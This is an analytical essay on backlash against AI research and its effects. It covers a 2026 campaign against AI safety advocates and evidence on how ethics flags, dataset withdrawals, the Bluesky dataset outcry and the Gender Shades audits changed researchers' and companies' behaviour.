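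Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, investigated who was promoting the attacks. He used keyword searches to collect over 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and attacking METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Only some dealt with policy, such as the argument that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine rose sharply right after Coxon resigned.

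Johnston traced much of the activity to overlapping groups of accounts, including those of the White House, Sacks's podcast, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Leading the Future, a political fund that the firm helps to finance. He concluded that this was a concerted campaign. His evidence is good on who took part but weaker on coordination, because people with the same interests would have reacted to the same event at the same time without coordinating. He also searched for accounts that pushed the narrative, so his sample cannot show what share of the criticism came from industry. Johnston concedes that some of the loudest critics had no known industry ties. Model Republic, which published his analysis, has links to the Midas Project, an AI advocacy group, so he was not a neutral observer.

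Company filings provide firmer evidence of one connection. Hashim (2026) reports in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that opposes AI regulation, are senior executives at Sacks's investment firm, Craft Ventures. Craft replied that it was neither a donor nor involved, and that employees may serve on boards in a personal capacity. The group's founder, Taylor Budowich, had promised to support politicians who stood with the president and "hold accountable the ones who don't", according to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*. Hashim found no sign that the group ever spent the $100 million it had planned for the midterms. He also cites evidence from the Midas Project that paid influencers had spread some of the group's videos.

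### The campaigners' own case

Sacks and his allies argue that a few rich donors organised the warnings. According to Fortune (2025), Sacks wrote in November 2025 that distrust of AI was not organic, and pointed to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture. She had documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, and traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism. The donors included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder later convicted of fraud.

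Others applied the argument to the events of 2026. In July, some 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for a Stanford student newspaper, Wang (2026) linked the leaders of a non-profit that had helped with the letter to organisations in the effective altruism movement. The letter had disclosed the non-profit's help. Shared employers and donors make it likely that these people knew and supported each other, but they do not explain why 1,300 employees would sign something that could slow their own companies.

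Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had at first taken Coxon's story at face value, made the case against him in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He wrote that Coxon had received a scholarship of $20,159 in 2022 from a foundation that Moskovitz set up with his wife, though he called the exact figure "online gossip". In his view, Coxon was a committed believer who had joined the laboratories to change them from inside. If so, the popular story of a programmer who became frightened by his own work is misleading. But Goertzel also thought that Coxon's fears were heartfelt, and Coxon had quit two months before his shares were due. If Coxon already held these fears when he joined, that doesn't make them less sincere or affect whether the danger is real.

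The argument about conflicts of interest is more serious. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a loop in which companies commission safety tests, the testers publicise alarming results, donors pay for journalism about them, and the resulting fear increases demand for testers. Some people who invest in the laboratories also fund the groups that assess them. METR and similar organisations would gain influence from a law that required outside testing, and readers should know that. The same article criticises METR because its chief executive favours open borders, which has no bearing on the quality of its tests. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) also questions the independence of groups that warn about AI.

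Both sides had money. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which advocates AI safety, while Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Leading the Future had started with over $100 million, some of it from OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) reported that by October the group was reporting no new donations for the quarter, and that funds favouring safety rules had become a major force. Money can explain how a message spreads, but it isn't a reason to discount only one side's arguments.

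### Did anyone go quiet?

The campaign did not end the warnings. According to Goertzel, Coxon told Time magazine that he hoped to do more to inform the public about AI. Forlini thought that public hostility to AI had grown since the attacks began, and cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That does not prove that the attacks backfired, since weeks of news coverage of Coxon's resignation could have had the same effect. In October a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who had called effective altruism "dangerous", to set up a way to report AI incidents.

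All of this concerns people who were already public advocates. A junior researcher who decided not to sign a letter, or not to apply for a job at METR, would not show up in a poll or a list of donations. Kempner's survey had the same gap, because it covered only scientists successful enough to hold their own grants.

People who build AI have also become more guarded, but in response to violence rather than criticism. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report from July, describes an attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's house in April and several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Executives were reconsidering their personal security and how they talked about their products. More careful public statements don't necessarily mean that a company has changed its research.

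## Studies that measured what criticism changes

Surveys like Kempner's depend on what researchers remember and are willing to admit. Several teams have instead compared papers, datasets and commercial software before and after criticism. Most of the criticism they studied was calmer and more formal than an outcry on X, so their results apply only partly to online backlash.

### Harm becomes a question on the submission form

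In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers should expect authors to discuss the possible harms of their work as well as its benefits. NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea in 2020, requiring a broader impact statement with every submission and letting reviewers flag papers for review by a team of ethics experts. The rule followed a published proposal and two years of workshops, which fits Iason Gabriel's view that no single paper was the tipping point. Outcries over papers may have made the rule easier to adopt, but no evidence links it to any particular one.

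Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long, the shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, was 4,337 words. About 10% of the papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed for work with no foreseeable application. The share was 25% among theory papers and 2% among applications papers.

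Authors also preferred to write about benefits. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. This measure is crude, as Ashurst and colleagues admit, because an author who mentions healthcare probably means it as a benefit, even without using a synonym of "positive". They also cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and nearly half had spent less than one.

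Some researchers complained on social media about the requirement itself. In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, explaining that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Ashurst and colleagues think the hostility may also have contributed to the requirement's removal, so public pressure may have weakened a rule about harmful research.

At the same time, the organisers gave ethics reviewers more power. When Pedro Domingos complained in December 2020 that ethics reviews were getting papers rejected, the conference could not yet reject a paper on ethical grounds alone. It began allowing such rejections in 2021, when it rejected one paper and conditionally accepted several others.

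Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found that only 32.9% of the 2021 papers discussed societal impact, so most authors had probably discussed it the year before because they had to. In a random sample of 231 statements, only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and 2.2% (five papers) carried one out. Many authors left the problem to users of their method or to future research.

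Liu and colleagues also read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers. Reviewers asked authors to add text in two-thirds of the reviews and to remove something in 6.3%. The papers' authors replied to 56 of the reviews and accepted at least part of the advice each time. One team agreed to stop using Tiny Images, a collection of photos that its creators had already withdrawn, and said it had used the collection only because an earlier paper had. The sample probably leaves out the most serious disputes, because the reviews of 215 rejected papers are not public.

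Some ethics reviewers refused to blame one team for a problem that the whole field shared. One wrote that no single team should have to answer for using two well-established photo collections. Online critics are often less careful about this. For example, they blamed Anthropic for behaviour that its rivals' models also showed.

### 446 papers after an ethics flag

Authors can easily agree with a reviewer while their paper is under review. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) checked what authors did afterwards. They studied ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers.

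1. They collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and searched for reviews in which someone had ticked "Flag for ethics review". They found 2,498 flagged submissions. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.
2. They kept the 1,857 papers that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. The original reviewers no longer had any hold over these.
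3. Authors often change a paper's title or co-authors, so the team searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for title variants, surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. This gave 6,618 candidates, of which they kept the 601 best matches.
4. They read each pair and found that 446 were the same project.

Four researchers then located the ethical concern in each original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

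| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical (claims, limitations, discussion of harms) | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures (consent, access, release, oversight) | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods (data, models, evaluations, experimental design) | 5 | 1.1% |

In 83% of cases, the authors ignored the concern or changed only the text (reframing). In the other 76 papers (17%), they took steps such as removing people's identifiers, obtaining consent or adding safety tests.

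Even the 17% may overstate the flags' influence. A team might have added a safety test anyway, and the study has no comparison group of unflagged rejected papers. But some authors may have changed nothing because the flag was mistaken. Nishi and colleagues did not count how many flags were justified, and in six of the 25 cases they examined closely, the relevant practice was in place before the flag.

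Those 25 review histories help explain the counts. Authors often answered an ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but after a rejection the concessions tended to disappear from the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. In one case that reviewer gave the paper a 6, while the others, who had raised no ethical concern, gave it 4s and 5s, so its authors had little reason to think that the ethical concern had led to the rejection.

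The team also invited 25 authors to be interviewed, and three agreed. One described the resubmitted papers as "mostly similar", with another table or more metrics. Another accepted several of the reviewers' concerns as "fair points" and recruited 5,000 people for a further round of annotation, but still described peer review as "really about an editorial process". The third had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. Three volunteers cannot represent the field, though their accounts are consistent with the counts.

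The biggest gap, which Nishi and colleagues acknowledge, is that they could not see projects that authors had abandoned because of a flag. They found no later version of 1,411 of the 1,857 papers. Some of those authors may have given up, while others may not have published yet or may have changed the paper beyond recognition. If flags affected none of the 1,411 projects, they changed the research in at most 76 of the 1,857 (4%). If flags ended all 1,411, the share could be as high as 80%. Neither extreme is likely, since researchers drop rejected papers for many reasons, but the range is too wide to show whether ethics flags deter anyone.

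The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, whose authors had more reason to keep their promises.

Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require authors to disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence when they resubmit a paper. An independent ethics reviewer would reassess the concern, and the authors could dispute it, so a mistaken flag need not count against a paper for years. They also suggest an ethics check before the full submission, when authors can still change how they collect their data.

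### What the flags can tell us about backlash

The 17% can't be used to estimate how often online backlash changes research. An ethics flag comes from an anonymous reviewer and concerns a paper. ICLR publishes its reviews, but researchers can submit a rejected paper elsewhere without mentioning them. An online outcry is public and personal, and anyone who searches for the author's name may find it years later.

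This could make backlash more effective than a flag. Critics can keep complaining for as long as the work is online, whereas reviewers lose their leverage once they reject a paper. The PULSE team had publicly promised a section on bias, so it had to deliver one. Backlash is also harder on authors personally. An author who receives a flag may think little of it, but one who receives death threats may choose a different subject next time, and comparing two versions of a paper would not reveal that change.

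In other ways an outcry is weaker than peer review. A reviewer can ask for something specific and withhold a good score until the authors agree, whereas a crowd on X may want several different things and can't offer a place at a conference.

Conference review and online backlash both come after a project is finished, when the text is the easiest thing to change. If authors mostly rewrite the text even when acceptance at a leading conference is at stake, it is unsurprising that they do the same after an outcry. I expect criticism to have a bigger effect on research that has not started yet, but none of these studies measures that.

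### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Withdrawing a dataset is a bigger concession than rewording a paper, and other people can check whether it worked. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) followed two datasets that their creators took offline after criticism: MS-Celeb-1M, a set of face photos from Microsoft, and DukeMTMC, which contained more than 14 hours of surveillance video that researchers recorded on Duke University's campus in 2014.

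The critics Harvey and Laplace had investigated how researchers collected and used such images. On their page *Duke MTMC Dataset*, they write that the dataset's author withdrew it in response to their report. One of the dataset's creators apologised in June 2019 and admitted that the team had broken the ethics board's guidelines. Microsoft told the press that it had removed its photos because "the research challenge is over", but it did so within days of the second of two critical reports, and the end of a challenge is not usually a reason to delete the data. Criticism very probably caused both withdrawals.

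Peng and colleagues date them to April 2019. They then read a 20% sample of the papers that cited each dataset or a derivative of it, and looked for copies.

| After the withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | Still on Academic Torrents and Archive.org | No copy found |
| Derived datasets that still offered the original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories that still offered models trained on the data | 20 | None |
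| Uses in papers from 2020, within the sample | 54 | 73 |

If the sample is typical, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M about 270 times in 2020 papers and DukeMTMC about 365 times. These are probably underestimates, because Peng and colleagues could not find every derived dataset. The team had reported earlier, in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, that many of the papers appeared in the field's most prestigious conferences, whose reviewers evidently accepted the use of the data. Some of the papers must have been under way before April 2019, but that can't explain why those conferences accepted them.

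Most of the later use was through derived datasets such as DukeMTMC-ReID, a cropped version of the Duke video for testing whether software can recognise the same person again. Researchers used it far more often than the original, and its makers could probably produce it automatically with little effort. This displacement of the original began before the critics arrived, and other people already had the data they needed when the Duke team deleted its files.

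The creators also failed to explain themselves. Microsoft's page for its dataset contained only filler text, and Duke's stopped loading. The apology for DukeMTMC was not published through any official channel. Researchers who wanted the data could not easily learn that anyone had objected to it.

Licences didn't help much either. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research with its photos, but just three of the 21 code repositories offering models trained on them carried the same restriction.

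Tiny Images may show how a withdrawal can work better. After two researchers, Prabhu and Birhane, objected to the dataset's offensive labels and the lack of consent, its creators withdrew it and published a notice. In 2021 a NeurIPS ethics reviewer could therefore ask researchers to replace it in a new paper, and they agreed. That is only one paper, but it had a clear notice and a reviewer with some power, and most later uses of the face datasets had neither.

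Dataset use may also decline over time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that only four GitHub projects were still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier research. The two teams searched differently, so the real decline may be smaller.

Withdrawing datasets also hinders critics. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, whose work Peng and colleagues discuss, pointed out that researchers need access to these collections to understand the systems trained on them.

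### One million Bluesky posts, then 298 million

The face datasets spread before anyone complained. On the social network Bluesky, most of the copying came afterwards.

On 26 November 2024 Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, uploaded one million public Bluesky posts to the company's site for use in research. The dataset included the writers' names. Hundreds of users replied angrily that nobody had asked their permission. Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* describes profanity and accusations of theft, and says that people who work on AI felt unwelcome on the platform afterwards.

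The outcry clearly led van Strien to remove the data. He had done so by the next day, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). He wrote that he had wanted to support people building tools for Bluesky but had "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection".

A week later, 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* described the datasets that had replaced it. One user had uploaded two million posts "for you to have fun :)" and another had uploaded eight million. An anonymous user had uploaded 298 million, with a mocking dialogue in which someone complains about being in the dataset and the uploader tells them not to post. There were at least six more datasets. Later in December, an account called Aranym added sets of 30, 40 and 50 million posts.

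Some of this might have happened anyway, since Bluesky publishes every post in a public feed that anyone can record. But the mockery suggests that at least one uploader was provoking the critics on purpose. 404 Media called it the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it.

The protest worked on van Strien, who shared the protesters' values. He cared about consent and his professional reputation, while an anonymous troll had no reputation to lose. Hugging Face could have acted against the larger copies, as it had against GPT-4chan, but they were still on its site on 3 December. Margaret Mitchell, the company's chief ethics scientist, said she was trying to address as much as she could.

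Bluesky's users would have been better off if the critics had asked van Strien to fix the dataset rather than delete it. Earlier that year, other researchers had used 235 million Bluesky posts, but they had anonymised them and told users how to opt out. A corrected version of van Strien's data could have met the same standard, though it would not have stopped the trolls or satisfied users who objected to any collection without consent.

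### Naming the companies behind biased software

Public criticism worked much better with commercial face analysis. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, who later argued with LeCun over PULSE, tested how accurately software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) classified faces as male or female. *Gender Shades* reported error rates of 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.0% at Microsoft and 0.3% at IBM for lighter-skinned men.

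Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies in December 2017, then published them with the companies' names in February 2018. The New York Times covered the study, and a video and a website helped spread it. This used public embarrassment to change what companies did, but it was not an outcry against individuals.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups (lighter- and darker-skinned men and women).

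| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

The three named companies' error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. In August 2018, Amazon still misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%.

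Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving, but from a worse start. The companies named in the audit were also not chosen at random. The main evidence that the audit prompted the updates is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced them. All three named companies released new versions within seven months.

### Why the audits worked, and what they missed

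Gender Shades found that some commercial systems misclassified the gender of about a third of darker-skinned women. The companies and their customers therefore knew what needed to improve, whereas a company accused of racism in general can respond with a promise to do better. Critics of Delphi or the "gaydar" classifier had no comparable error rate to cite, since they objected partly to the purpose of the work.

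Each company could also fix its own product, because it ran the software on its own servers, sold access to it, and could replace the old version for its customers. Microsoft had no such control over copies of MS-Celeb-1M. Better accuracy was good for business as well, and because the audit named three competitors at once, none wanted to be the last to improve.

IBM reported that its new software misclassified only 3.46% of darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. The figures differed partly because IBM counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. Without the second test, the public would have had only IBM's figure. Ethics flags at ICLR have no equivalent check, since the next reviewers may never learn that there was a problem.

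*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reported a third test, run in October 2019, after Amazon had been named. It used photos of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. Amazon's gap on gender classification was 0.5 percentage points and Microsoft's was 0.25. The gap at Clarifai, which no one had audited before, was 19.1. The photos differed from those in the earlier audits, so Amazon's 0.5 is not directly comparable with its earlier 31.4, but Clarifai's result shows that the new photos were not easy for every system.

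When the same test had the software guess a person's age to within eight years, the gap between the groups was 29.5 points at Microsoft and 29.1 at Amazon, and darker-skinned women again had the worst results. Nobody had audited the companies on age. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may lead companies to fix only the task that the auditors test. This seems likely, although the evidence covers only two companies and one other task.

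Fixing one fault can also cause another. IBM responded to the first audit by building a more varied collection of faces, Diversity in Faces, from Flickr photos whose subjects had not agreed to be in a face recognition dataset. Critics had made much the same complaint about MS-Celeb-1M.

An error rate also could not show whether companies should sell software that sorts people into male and female at all. Raji and colleagues warn that an audit can make such a task seem normal, and that even a correct answer can do harm, for instance by reinforcing stereotypes or excluding people who are neither. Alex Hanna had raised a similar objection to generating faces from voices. IBM left the face recognition market in June 2020, two years after it improved its software.
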